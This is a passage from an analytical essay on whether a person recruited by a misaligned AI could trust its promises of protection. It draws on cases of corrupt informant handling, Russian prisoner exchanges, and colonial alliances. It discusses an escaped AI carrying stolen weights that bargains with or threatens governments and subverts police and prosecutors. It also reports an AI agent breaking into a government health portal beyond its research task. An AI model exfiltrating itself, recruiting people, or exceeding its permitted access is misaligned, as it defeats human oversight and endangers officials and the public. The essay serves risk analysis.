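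Bulger's own claim avoided this weakness because he said a prosecutor, O'Sullivan, had made the promise. Bulger's lawyers said that O'Sullivan gave him immunity sometime before December 1984 and that it lasted until 1989. At the end of his trial, Bulger told the judge he had received it for protecting O'Sullivan's life.

O'Sullivan had died by then. Bulger produced no document or sworn statement, and he turned down a hearing where he could have presented evidence. A Justice Department official who had supervised O'Sullivan swore that O'Sullivan would have needed approval for such a deal and had never asked for it. The judge did not let Bulger present the claim to the jury, and Thompson upheld her decision. Bulger had not shown that anyone with authority made the promise or that he had relied on it.

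The technician could easily end up with the same problem. A corrupt official would want no record of their deal, but without one the technician could not prove it existed. An AI could forge a prosecutor's letter, but the letter would bind nobody. If the AI tricked a real prosecutor into signing an agreement, the technician might have a better claim. But courts interpret immunity agreements much like contracts, so the government could argue that fraud made this one invalid.

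### Why the protection ran out

Connolly's influence shrank when he left the FBI. As an agent, he could help keep Flemmi out of an indictment, but in 1994 he could only pass on a warning that he had to get from a serving official.

The protection had survived one change of handler, from Paul Rico to Connolly. By Flemmi's account, Rico advised him to flee when a state grand jury charged him with murder and a car bombing in 1969. More than four years later, Rico told him that he could come back and that the charges would be dropped, and they were. The arrangement lasted as long as the FBI wanted the two informants' information.

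Other agencies had their own reasons to pursue the gang. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Massachusetts State Police arrested Weeks in 1999. The FBI's secrecy may have made the federal case harder to stop. Wolf wrote in *United States v. Flemmi* (D. Mass. 2001) that the FBI had refused to tell the United States Attorney whether the two men were informants until the day before the indictment. By then the case was ready, and the grand jury indicted them anyway.

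Connolly's efforts to help also produced evidence against him. In 1997, he and Weeks sent Wolf an anonymous letter on Boston police letterhead. The letter, supposedly from three officers, claimed that investigators had obtained wiretaps illegally. The next year, he arranged for Flemmi to testify that Morris had given the warning about the indictment, although Morris had left Boston in 1991. Connolly hoped to weaken the case against the gang and hide his own part in the leak. The jury convicted him of obstructing justice on both counts.

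Weeks knew about both schemes, and prosecutors gave him a reason to talk. Martorano had begun negotiating with them in 1998. He admitted involvement in twenty murders, received a fourteen-year sentence in return for his cooperation, and left prison in 2007. Weeks made a deal after his arrest and had testified in five or six trials by the end of Bulger's trial. Flemmi eventually cooperated too.

Suppose protecting the technician takes five people, and each has a 10% chance of talking. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five stay silent is 59%. To reach the 92% he needs in the original example, each person's chance of talking has to be below about 1.7%. In practice, their decisions are connected, because once one person talks, the others have less to gain from silence.

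### What an AI might do better

An AI could avoid some of these weaknesses. It would not need a go-between like Weeks, and it would not retire as Connolly did after seventeen years in Boston. With access to a police database and a prosecutor's email, it could see what each office knew and act on that information. It could also contact many officials at once and learn what each wanted or feared.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This is the best-documented case of an AI agent gaining access to a government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the breach using emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally without the usual safeguards on its public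 models. After failing to get unpublished data from another agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password.

The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file and read it back. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), it also copied unpublished statistics, which were totals containing no personal information. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

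The Australian government did not notice the breach. OpenAI had found it by 12 August, almost two months later, while reviewing its models' past activity. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency's address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month and said that investigators would examine why government systems had missed it, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

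In November, his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* lists plans for a new regulator and compulsory breach reporting, and says the government will consider making it a crime for companies to fail to prevent harm by their models. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The technician can't expect to avoid an investigation for the same reason, since a company that finds a drive missing will probably call the police.

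OpenAI also told the New South Wales government that an agent had accessed another system without permission. The premier said an agent had entered a research database at the state's crime statistics office, which is the closest any of these agents is known to have come to the justice system. OpenAI told a parliamentary committee that it now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had let it notify the state within 48 hours.

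An AI agent can therefore get into government files without the government noticing for weeks. But neither of these agents is known to have changed a record about a person or influenced an official's decision. The Medicare agent was trying to answer a research question, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how well an agent could hide if it tried. OpenAI discovered the agent's activity from the company's own records, which an agent trying to protect an operative would also have to avoid or alter.

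### Access to files and control of a case

Access to police systems would not give an AI control over a prosecution. If it deleted the file on the technician, the detective would still remember the case, and the data centre would still have its camera footage. Somebody would ask what had happened to the file, and the police would then have a second crime to investigate. The technician would be an obvious person to question.

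Reading the file would be safer for the AI and perhaps more useful to him. The AI could learn that the police had a warrant and warn him, as Connolly warned Bulger. But he would then have to live in hiding, and his $5,000 fee would not come close to compensating him for that.

The AI could also try to influence the people who decide the case. The software maintainer in the UK government's tests resisted an agent's false identities, and a prosecutor who refuses a bribe or a threat can also report it. Contacting more officials improves the AI's chances of success but creates more possible witnesses. The AI's access could also end much sooner than Connolly's career did, because the agency may fix the flaw or the developer may shut the AI down.

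The AI would be much better placed if officials themselves gave it the job of, for example, sorting complaints, summarising evidence and recommending which cases the police should pursue. Connolly's handling of the liquor store shows how useful that position could be. When the gang took over the store, the owner's wife turned to her uncle, a Boston police detective, who went to Connolly. Connolly told him nothing could be done unless the owner wore a recording device, which the detective thought too dangerous. Connolly took no action and never told his superiors. An AI that sorted complaints could quietly give the data centre's report a low priority. It would still fail if an officer read the report himself, or if the company complained to an agency that did not use the AI.

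An AI could keep its promise if it controlled the information reaching police, prosecutors and judges everywhere the case might go. But it would hardly need the technician, because it could probably copy the data without anyone carrying a drive, or get a court to order the data centre to hand it over.

The promise would be most useful from an AI that controls the software in some offices but still needs people to move things. The technician would find it very hard to tell whether he was dealing with such an AI. The AI could show him a page from a confidential police file, but that would prove only that it could read the file.

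## Shelter by a state: Krasikov, Marsalek and a deal between an AI and a government

A government can protect an operative even if it has no influence over the police looking for him. It can refuse to hand him over if he is on its territory, or offer something in exchange for his release if another country has jailed him. Russia has done both in recent years, for two men whose cases are unusually well documented.

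### What Russia paid for Krasikov

In August 2019, Vadim Krasikov shot dead Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, a Georgian citizen who had once fought Russian troops in Chechnya, in a Berlin park. Passers-by saw Krasikov change his clothes, shave off his beard and dump his bicycle in a pond, and police arrested him within minutes, according to Escritt's *Vadim Krasikov, the Russian hitman sprung from German jail in prisoner swap*. He had official Russian papers in a false name, and insisted at his trial that he was a construction engineer on holiday. The judge called the murder "state terrorism", and the court sentenced Krasikov to life in prison in 2021.

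Russia got Krasikov back on 1 August 2024, in the largest prisoner exchange with the West since the Cold War. Eight people returned to Moscow, and Russia and its ally Belarus freed 16, including the American journalist Evan Gershkovich and several prominent Russian dissidents. Litvinova (2024) reports in *Russia acknowledges Kremlin operatives were among citizens freed in prisoner swap* that President Vladimir Putin met the plane with an honour guard, embraced the returning prisoners, and promised them state awards and a "talk about your future". The next day, the Kremlin admitted that Krasikov was an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, after years of denying any part in the murder.

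Krasikov seems to have done well since. UNIAN's *Кілер Кремля Красиков міг повернутися до "роботи"*, citing a book by Gershkovich, reports that leaked camera footage from August 2025 shows him at a military airfield near Moscow and that another recording shows him driving a new BMW. Gershkovich wonders whether Krasikov has gone back to work for the FSB, but the footage isn't enough to tell.

In ABC News' *In the prisoner swap, Putin's signals that Russia won't forget its security*, the analyst Nigel Gould-Davies calls the numbers a "striking departure" from earlier exchanges, in which Russia insisted on getting back at least as many people as it released. Abbas Gallyamov, a former Putin speechwriter, thinks the purpose was to ensure the loyalty of the "spies, killers and other people" Putin uses abroad.

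What Russia gave up to get Krasikov back matters because any recruiter can promise a rescue, including one who has no intention of attempting it. Suppose a Russian officer thinks there is a 50% chance that his government is committed to bringing its people home. A promise gives him no evidence either way, since both a committed and an uncommitted government would make it. But suppose a committed government would make an exchange like this one 80% of the time, and an uncommitted one only 10% of the time. After seeing Krasikov return, the officer should raise his estimate to about 89%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a rescue that requires major concessions is better evidence than a promise.

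Russia may have given up less than the number of prisoners it freed would imply. Gallyamov also said that the Kremlin did not regard the freed dissidents as much of a threat, and another analyst expected them to struggle to reach Russians from abroad. A government that jails people on political charges can also replace the prisoners it gives up. Krasikov, meanwhile, spent almost five years in custody before he was freed. A $5,000 fee would be far too little to compensate the data centre technician for five years in a cell, even if he were certain that somebody would get him out at the end.

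### Marsalek in Moscow and six Bulgarians in Britain

Jan Marsalek, an Austrian, was chief operating officer of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020 after failing to account for €1.9 billion. German investigators suspect him of fraud. *A Window Into the Moscow Life of Wirecard's Jan Marsalek* (Diehl, Dobrokhotov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stanislav Petlinsky, a contact in Russian intelligence, arranged a private jet to take him to Belarus before Germany had issued an arrest warrant. Russian agents then brought him to Moscow. Petlinsky denies that Russian intelligence ever recruited him. Two of the reporters had been targets of Marsalek's surveillance, so they are not neutral, but the article draws on travel records, phone data and photographs as well as interviews.

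Marsalek has used at least six identities in Russia. One of them, "Alexander Nelidov", never existed but has a genuine Russian passport and a past in eastern Ukraine. The Insider, one of the outlets in the investigation, explains that Russian intelligence had taken control of public records in the occupied Donbas region and could add invented people to them retroactively.

Reporters found Marsalek despite the false name. They got a phone number for "Nelidov" from leaked Russian databases, and its location data showed 304 connections to a phone mast near the FSB's headquarters. They also photographed him in the street. Being found made little difference to Marsalek, whereas police arrested Whitey Bulger as soon as they found him in California. When Germany asked Russia for legal assistance in 2021, Russian authorities replied that they knew nothing of Marsalek's presence and suggested asking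 Kazakhstan.

Marsalek's safety has conditions. Diehl and colleagues found evidence that he works for the FSB and has travelled to the front in Ukraine, where Russian security sources say he has fought. He can't safely visit most of Europe, and one German official said the police could wait for him to "take a trip one day and be recognized". Austria is considering taking away his citizenship, which would leave him even more dependent on Russia.

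Some of the people who helped Marsalek stayed where the police could arrest them. Prosecutors in Vienna have charged a former Austrian member of parliament with arranging his flight to Belarus, according to Charter 97's *Экс-депутата Австрии будут судить за помощь в побеге мошенника-миллиардера в Беларусь* (2026). As of January 2026, the court had not set a trial date.

Six Bulgarians living in Britain fared much worse. Between 2020 and 2023, they followed journalists for Russia, tried and failed to find a Kazakh dissident's new address in London, and prepared to collect the phone details of Ukrainian soldiers training at an American base in Stuttgart. They took orders from a Russian agent who called himself Rupert Ticz. Prosecutors say that Ticz was Marsalek, though the group's leader, Orlin Roussev, does not accept this. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2025) sets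 out what each of them did, what they earned and how they were punished.

| Person | Role | Money the court could trace | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlin Roussev | Led the group and planned all six operations | Substantial cryptocurrency payments, total unknown | 10 years 8 months |
| Biser Dzhambazov | Roussev's deputy, who often directed the others | Just over €204,000 | 10 years 2 months |
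| Katrin Ivanova | Took part in five operations and followed targets onto flights | At least €149,978 | 9 years 8 months |
| Tihomir Ivanchev | Carried out surveillance in two operations | At least €15,949 | 8 years |
| Vanya Gaberova | Carried out surveillance in three operations | At least €28,405 | 6 years 8 months 3 weeks |
| Ivan Stoyanov | Played a limited part in three operations | Just over €12,000 | 5 years 3 weeks |

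Gaberova's and Stoyanov's sentences are shorter partly because Hilliard credited them for months spent in immigration detention. The defendants will serve half of their terms in prison and then face deportation to Bulgaria. Roussev must also pay £180,768 under a confiscation order, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. Ivanchev will spend about four years in prison for work that paid him roughly €16,000, some of which may have gone on expenses.

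Hilliard's remarks mention no promise to rescue any of them. Gaberova knew something about how Russia treated their handler, Marsalek, because she had photographed a wanted poster of him at Munich airport. Hilliard took this as a sign that she knew he was involved. If she took comfort from his still being free, she was relying on a poor guide to how Russia would treat her.

The police had arrested all six before the exchange that freed Krasikov, and none of them was part of it. This is weak evidence by itself, since they had not yet stood trial and Britain is not on UNIAN's list of the countries that took part. Nationality doesn't explain the difference in treatment, because Marsalek is a foreigner too. Marsalek had the advantage of already being in Russia, but Krasikov was in a German prison and Russia got him out through the exchange.

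Rank and usefulness explain more about whom Russia protected. Krasikov was an FSB officer who had served in a special unit with some of Putin's bodyguards, and Marsalek could run operations across Europe. Diehl and colleagues report that the Kremlin ignored a German offer to trade Krasikov for Marsalek. It later gave up many other prisoners to get Krasikov home, however. The Bulgarians were hired help, and Dominic Murphy, head of counter-terrorism at London's Metropolitan Police, said in The Record's *Russia’s ‘outsourced’ Bulgarian spy ring sentenced to more than 50 years* that some states now have their espionage "outsourced". A state can replace a hired surveillance team with another, so it has less reason to rescue the first.

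The CIA ranked its informants in much the same way. The technician, who has one drive to deliver, is more like Ivanchev than like Krasikov or Marsalek, the two men in Moscow.

### Shulman's bargain with a government

A misaligned AI has no territory, so it would have to persuade a government to shelter its operatives. Shulman described to Patel how an AI might become valuable enough to a government to ask for this. In his scenario, the United States and its allies lead in AI, and one of their systems escapes with a copy of its weights. It then approaches a country that has fallen behind or is shut out of the world system. Shulman named North Korea and said China or Russia might also be interested.

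The government would provide land, buildings and workers for server farms and robot factories under the AI's control. The AI would provide technology to help the country catch up with its rivals. Shulman thought that the AI's knowledge might be "worth as much as the planet", so it could offer a great deal.

He expected "trust issues" because each side could reasonably fear that the other would take what it wanted and stop cooperating. A government can't inspect an AI's intentions, and the AI couldn't sue if the government switched off its computers. The first steps are easier if the government can check the benefits immediately. For example, if the AI hands over a better chip design, engineers can test it before the government builds anything in return. The two sides can then exchange a little at a time, so neither risks much on any one step.

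This works while the government can still end the deal. The tests become less reassuring as the stakes rise, because a chip that performs as promised proves that the AI is capable but doesn't show what the AI will do once it controls enough factories to ignore the government.

Patel doubted that any government would get that far. He thought even China or Russia would not be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. He could more easily imagine the AI pretending to be a human organisation, such as a Japanese crime syndicate that wanted a server farm and could not rent one from Amazon.

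"One might hope that," Shulman replied. He thought the AI would have many arguments. It could say that it had never agreed to obey the people who happened to create it, that it had no wish to harm humanity, and that it could easily treat its helpers well. It could also threaten leaders, perhaps with weapons or by showing that it knew where they were. It could point out that if one government refused, another might accept.

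That last argument can be written down. Let G be what a government gains from the deal, R what it loses if a rival gets the deal instead, and D the expected harm to it if the AI gets help from anyone and later turns on humans. Let a be the chance that somebody else accepts if it refuses. If the harm is the same whoever helps, the government does better by accepting when

G + aR > (1 − a)D

Suppose G is 20, R is 30 and D is 200. If the government is sure that nobody else will accept, it compares a gain of 20 with a harm of 200 and refuses. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody else will, the left side rises to 44 and the right side falls to 40, so it accepts. The AI is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second the government thinks refusing would probably not prevent the danger.

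This answers part of Patel's objection, because a government that distrusts its rivals could accept without being stupid. Shulman was describing a world in which the great powers already distrust each other enough to neglect safety. If they could agree to refuse such offers and verify compliance, the value of a would fall and the argument would be much weaker. A government might also wonder why an AI with so much to offer needs its help, and conclude that D is very large. Shulman said that there is "a lot of resistance to persuasion" and that none of the AI's methods is guaranteed to work.

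He was imagining a far more powerful AI than one that has to pay a technician $5,000 to carry a drive. The technician could still help make the bargain possible, if the drive holds the AI's weights or the technology it plans to sell. But once the AI has a government behind it, it can use that government's spies and has less need of a man who has already done his job.

### Two promises in a row

If the AI tells the technician that a friendly government will take him in, his safety depends on the AI keeping that government's favour for as long as he needs shelter, and on the government honouring what the AI told him. The AI must also actually ask the government to take him, and he must reach the country before the police catch him.

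If he gives each promise a 60% chance of holding and the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. In the original example, this leaves an expected loss of $38,400 against his $5,000 fee. To reach the 92% he needs, he would have to be about 96% sure of each.

The two promises are probably not independent. A government is more likely to honour the AI's word while the AI is useful to it, which raises the combined chance above 36%. The combined chance can't exceed 60%, because both promises have to hold, and it could fall as low as 20% if the circumstances that favour one promise work against the other. For instance, an AI might keep its place by obeying a government that regards the AI's promises to foreigners as a nuisance. An AI that had got its server farm by posing as a crime syndicate, as Patel imagined, would be in an even worse position, since the government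 might disown everything the AI had said once it learned the truth.

### Why a government might hand him over

Exchanges happen when one side values a prisoner more than the side holding him does. Russia wanted Krasikov back more than Germany wanted to keep him. The government sheltering the technician, by contrast, would have little use for him after the theft, while his own government would want him badly, because he may be the best witness to what the AI did and how to find it. His own government might offer a captured spy, sanctions relief or a trade concession, and it would probably offer more if the AI were more damaging.

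Governments have given up much more notorious fugitives. Ilich Ramírez Sánchez, the Venezuelan terrorist known as Carlos the Jackal, was living in Sudan when its government let French agents take him to Paris in August 1994. Sudan wanted better relations with the West, and he was no longer of much use to anyone. A French court later sentenced him to life in prison.

The government might also quarrel with the AI. It would then have reason to suspect anyone the AI had brought into the country, and handing over the technician would be an easy way to show other countries that the partnership had ended. Or the government might want to deny that the partnership ever existed, which would be harder with the technician living in its capital. Russia could deny knowing where Marsalek was because it was willing to be disbelieved, but a small country that depends on foreign aid might not be.

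The technician can check some things before he touches the drive. He can ask the embassy whether his visa or residence permit is genuine, provided he finds the embassy's number himself. He can look up whether the country has an extradition treaty with his own and how it has treated other fugitives. Citizenship would protect him better than a visa, because some countries, including Russia, forbid the extradition of their own citizens. He could also visit first to see whether border guards let him in.

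A permit that he already holds also removes one of the two promises, because he keeps it even if the AI disappears the next day. Only the government's conduct matters from then on, which makes this the closest that shelter by a state comes to payment in advance.

But an ordinary visa proves only that a consulate approved an ordinary application. The officials who issued it may never have heard of the AI or the theft, and they may cancel it when his own government tells them about it. He needs assurance that the government knows what he is going to do and will shelter him anyway. Very few governments would put that in writing for a technician, and an AI could easily forge the letter. Applying for residence in a hostile country shortly before a drive goes missing would also give investigators an obvious place to start.

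### What happened to the allies of conquerors

Even if the government is sincere, it may not remain in charge. Shulman thought that human factions, each pursuing its own interests, might do much of an AI's work for it. He compared them to the local peoples who joined the conquistadors against the Aztecs. The conquistadors had better weapons than the Aztecs but were so outnumbered that they would have died fighting alone. Their local allies, whom they later subjugated, supplied the overwhelming majority of the army.

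Patel added the example of India, where the British East India Company, a trading company with its own army, allied with one kingdom against another. Mir Jafar's career in Bengal shows how such an alliance could turn out. He commanded troops for the ruler of Bengal, secretly made a deal with the Company, and held his men back at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. The Company kept its promise and put him on the throne, but he struggled to pay the enormous sums he had promised it and its officers in return. In 1760 it replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. When Mir Qasim proved too independent, the Company fought him and put Mir Jafar back. Mir Jafar died in 1765, and later that year the Company acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes for itself.

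Some allies did better. The people of Tlaxcala, who had fought beside the Spanish against the Aztecs, kept their own local government under Spanish rule. In 1591 the Crown gave Tlaxcalan families who settled its northern frontier an exemption from tribute and the right to ride horses and carry arms. Tlaxcalan leaders had to keep petitioning officials to respect their privileges. In India, the rulers of Hyderabad sided with the East India Company in the late eighteenth century and kept their throne throughout British rule. India annexed Hyderabad in 1948, the year after Britain left.

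These outcomes partly reflect what the stronger power still needed. The Spanish wanted loyal settlers on a dangerous frontier, and the British found it cheaper to let a friendly prince govern Hyderabad than to govern it themselves. Patel pointed out that conquerors also had a reason to preserve the wider population, since much of a territory's value lay in its people. He doubted that the same would apply to AIs. Shulman noted that an AI that greatly strengthened a few allies would need fewer of them. If robots eventually do the work, an AI may have less use for a friendly government than the British had for Hyderabad's. The comparison is loose and can't show what an AI would want, but on this point it probably makes the allies' prospects look better than they are.

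The technician's safety could therefore come to depend on the AI's promise instead of the government's. At first, the AI needs the government's favour, and the technician is safe as long as the government is willing to keep him. If the AI becomes more powerful than the government, the government needs the AI's favour, and his residence permit protects him only as far as the AI allows. The AI might still keep its old bargain, but if it didn't, he would have no one else to protect him. The Company put Mir Jafar back on his throne because it needed a compliant ruler again, but the AI would probably have no further need for a technician who has lost his access to the data centre.

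## Whether the AI would keep its word

The East India Company's bargain with Mir Jafar also appears in a footnote to *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. It promises that if people let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, it will spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse, because the AI would not keep its promise.

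### Why they expect a broken promise

People often keep a promise even after the other side has nothing left to offer. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this sense of honour to evolution. A reputation for keeping promises was useful among people who dealt with each other repeatedly. But natural selection could not easily produce an instinct to keep only the promises that benefited the person keeping them, so it produced a general distaste for cheating. They doubt that gradient descent, the process that adjusts an AI's weights during training, would happen to produce the same distaste. Human honour has also often failed when one side was much stronger, as when Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans.

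An AI with no sense of honour might still keep its word if breaking it would have bad consequences for the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would face no such consequences, because nobody could punish it. They compare this to the end of a repeated game. If two players know they will play exactly ten rounds, each has a reason to cooperate early on, since the other can retaliate in the next round, but either can safely cheat in the tenth. A party that becomes strong enough to ignore retaliation is in the same position as a player in the tenth round.

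They also consider an AI that can bind itself, which people still could not distinguish from one that was lying or mistaken about itself. The AI could offer people tools for reading its mind, but they would not know whether the tools worked. Computer programs can sometimes solve this problem between themselves. For example, MIRI's researchers designed a program called FairBot, which reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. People cannot read an AI's mind well enough to do the same.

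Even an AI that sincerely promises safety may be unable to bind the superintelligence it becomes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most adults do not feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four, but they warn against taking this comparison too far.

### Buying protection like a used car

They illustrate the difficulty of telling honest from dishonest parties with a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the seller, who says it works, wants $8,000. If half of all sellers are honest, the car is worth $5,000 on average, so the buyer should expect to lose $3,000. The buyer should expect to profit only if more than 80% of sellers are honest.

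The data centre technician is buying protection in much the same way. In the original example, his expected loss is $60,000, so protection that works is worth $60,000 to him. He accepts that expected loss for a fee of $5,000, so he is in effect paying $55,000 for the protection.

| | Used car | Protection for the technician |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the seller is honest | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Value if the seller is lying | Nothing | Nothing |
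| Price | $8,000 | $55,000 |
| Share of honest sellers needed | 80% | About 92% |

This is the same 92% as before, but here it describes the recruiters he might meet, assuming that the honest ones can always deliver.

Even a high share of honest sellers may not protect the buyer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe sellers who are smarter than the buyer and can tell whether he knows anything about cars. These sellers offer working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else. An AI could likewise have an excellent record with people who can check what it does and still cheat the technician.

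### A smaller bargain

The essay is about humanity's bargain with a superintelligence. An AI that has to pay someone $5,000 to carry a drive is far less powerful, but some of the argument still applies.

Telling a sincere AI from a lying one is at least as hard for the technician as for a research laboratory. A laboratory can test an AI thousands of times and examine its weights, whereas the technician has only a conversation that the AI controls.

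The problem of later versions could affect a human operative sooner than it would affect humanity. He may need protection for ten years, while AI companies often replace their models within months. *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons why a successor may not share an earlier AI's goals. If training produces those goals more or less by accident, two misaligned AIs are unlikely to end up with the same ones, and an AI that cares mainly about itself has no reason to expect a successor to care about it. A successor might therefore take over the accounts of the AI that recruited him without being committed to protecting him.

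An operative might be dealing with more than one party when the AI makes its promise. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that nobody knows whether a deal with one chat session would bind the model's other sessions. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a related problem, in which an AI acts as if it had different goals depending on its instructions or the date. Although the taxonomy says people could still make some very limited deals with such an AI, a promise to look after somebody for ten years is not that limited.

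The argument about punishment applies least well, because the AI's developers can still shut it down and the technician may be able to help them find it. The argument about honour is harder to judge, because Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals.

### An AI that will need more recruits

An AI that expects to go on hiring people has a practical reason to keep its word. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both, where each side can lose more by ending the relationship than it gains by cheating once.

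A covert recruiter has no courts to rely on, but it may still care about future business. Let C be the cost of keeping a promise, w the value to the AI of each further job, and δ the chance after each job that there will be another. If all its recruits would stop working for it once it broke its word, an AI that cares only about results keeps the promise when

C < wδ / (1 − δ)

| Chance of another job (δ) | Value of all future jobs, at $10,000 each |
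|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 |
| 80% | $40,000 |
| 90% | $90,000 |
| 95% | $190,000 |

If protecting an operative costs $100,000, the AI gains from keeping its word only when the chance of another job is above about 91%. An AI that ran a busy network of couriers who knew one another might well meet this condition.

The technician has only one drive to steal, so protecting him earns the AI future cooperation only if other recruits are watching. Even a courier who works for the AI regularly is vulnerable, because the AI may know which errand is the last and he probably doesn't. The ten-round game leaves out this difference.

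### Whether low cost is enough

Protecting its operatives might take so little of a rich AI's resources that the AI would need hardly any reason to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would not give up even a small amount to keep a promise when it could lie instead.

Mohseni's model helps show when it matters that a promise is cheap to keep. In the model, α is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goals. Suppose a lawyer costs $100,000 and would save the technician $150,000. If the AI could get $100,000 worth of what it wants with the same money, it pays for the lawyer only if α is above 0.4. If it is capable enough to get $1 million worth, α has to be above about 0.87. These thresholds depend on measuring both sides in dollars, but Mohseni proves a general result of this kind. As an AI with insatiable goals becomes more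 capable, the α it needs approaches 1 if humans are to stay as well off as they were before AI.

So an AI that always has another use for its money won't be generous just because it is rich. Low cost is a much better reason to expect generosity from an AI with limited wants, because it loses almost nothing by giving away money it has no use for. *Making deals with early schemers* considers several such AIs, including one that wants only a modest kind of well-being for itself. The technician can't tell which kind of AI he is dealing with.

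Competition could also remove generous AIs. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources spread faster. A variant that supports its former operatives has less money to run copies of itself. In the model, alignment with humans lasts only if somebody reliably penalises the variants that lack it. Operatives could do this by refusing to work for variants that had abandoned people, but only if they could identify them.

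### What training might do

Today's AIs learn from huge amounts of human writing, and their developers train them to be honest, so they might keep promises out of habit. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six simple games. In one, each player chooses whether to volunteer for a task. A volunteer gets nothing, while a player who stays out gets $1 if somebody else volunteers and loses $5 if nobody does. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do.

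On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. When a model could profit without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time, and when it could profit only at the group's expense, 38.4% of the time. In most cases, its written reasoning showed little or no awareness that it was breaking a promise.

These results probably overstate how readily the models would break a promise of their own. The researchers had chosen the announcements, told the models to maximise their payout, and attached no penalty to changing course. In a game with two options, a model that ignored its announcement would act against it about half the time. The results therefore suggest that the announcements had little influence on the models, not that the models set out to cheat. But a misaligned AI pursuing its own goal may be in a similar position to a model told to maximise its payout,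 and a promise with so little influence on the AI would not protect the technician for ten years.

An AI can also promise something it has no means of doing. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." In the simplest setup, the model had no tools, could not act until the user wrote again, and had not been told about these limits. Four small open models failed in 45.9% of their responses, mostly by promising to do things they could not do or claiming to have already done them. A more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%, though the researchers used it to grade the answers, including its own. Telling the small models about their limits cut their failures by nearly half in the setups where they could not do what the user asked.

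An AI capable of running a recruitment operation would presumably make this mistake less often. But if it told the technician "I'll warn you if the police start looking", he would not know whether it could find out, or would still be running by then.

Somebody else might also persuade the AI to drop its promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests this in a simulated workplace. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they made it to released them from it, while larger models dropped a promise when anyone directly told them they could. If larger models behave like this outside the simulation, a detective who got into the conversation could cancel the technician's protection by telling the AI that the technician no longer needed it.

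### An AI built to be honourable

Perhaps developers could deliberately build an AI that keeps its promises. *Honorable AI* proposes a deal in which such an AI would prevent the creation of other dangerous AIs for a thousand years and then leave humans half the universe. The AI would need to be unwilling to lie and able to turn itself into something that will carry out what it has decided to promise, but it would not need to share human values. If people offered it a deal that it preferred to no deal, it would first commit itself to keeping the deal, because only then could it truthfully say yes.

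The author argues that an AI could keep its word, because some humans would keep a promise even to strange aliens, and that honour should be easier to produce in an AI than a full set of human values. But nobody knows how to produce it, and the author guesses that finding out how might take a century. Dishonourable AIs would make the same promise, so developers would have to identify the honourable one beforehand.

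A misaligned AI could be honourable in this sense, since it might keep its word even if its goals were bad. The technician would then have a real reason to trust it, if he could tell that it was honourable. The way it talks might be a small clue. An AI that would not lie could not tell him "You will be safe" unless it was certain, and it could hardly be certain about what police, courts and foreign governments would do. It would have to give him a much less attractive answer that included the chance of failure, though a liar could copy that careful tone too.

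### The same problem from the AI's side

Researchers who want to make deals with misaligned AIs have thought hard about how the weaker party, which in their case is usually the AI, can trust the stronger one. If a company offered an AI computing time or money for admitting that it is misaligned, the AI would have good reason to suspect a trick. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people control much of what an AI sees and remembers, and routinely test it with invented situations. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that an AI can't easily tell its developer from an impostor, and that no law stops people from defrauding it.

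The technician is in a similar position when dealing with an AI recruiter. He can leave the conversation, phone a friend and remember yesterday's promises, which gives him some advantages over an AI in a laboratory. But the recruiter chooses most of the evidence he sees, and if he refuses, it can try a different story on someone else.

A human operative lacks the safeguards that have been proposed to help AIs trust companies. Redwood Research suggests that a company reserve a particular string of characters for honest messages, and Forethought's version uses a pair of tags that the company filters out of everybody else's messages. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* proposes a human third party whom the AI has to trust, but whose contract with the company a court can enforce. Redwood Research also wants companies to compensate AIs that lose out by helping people, especially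 if someone deceived the AIs.

| Remedy for an AI | What it depends on | The technician's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A signal reserved for honest messages | The company stops others from using it | Nobody can stop a dishonest AI from copying an honest one's signal |
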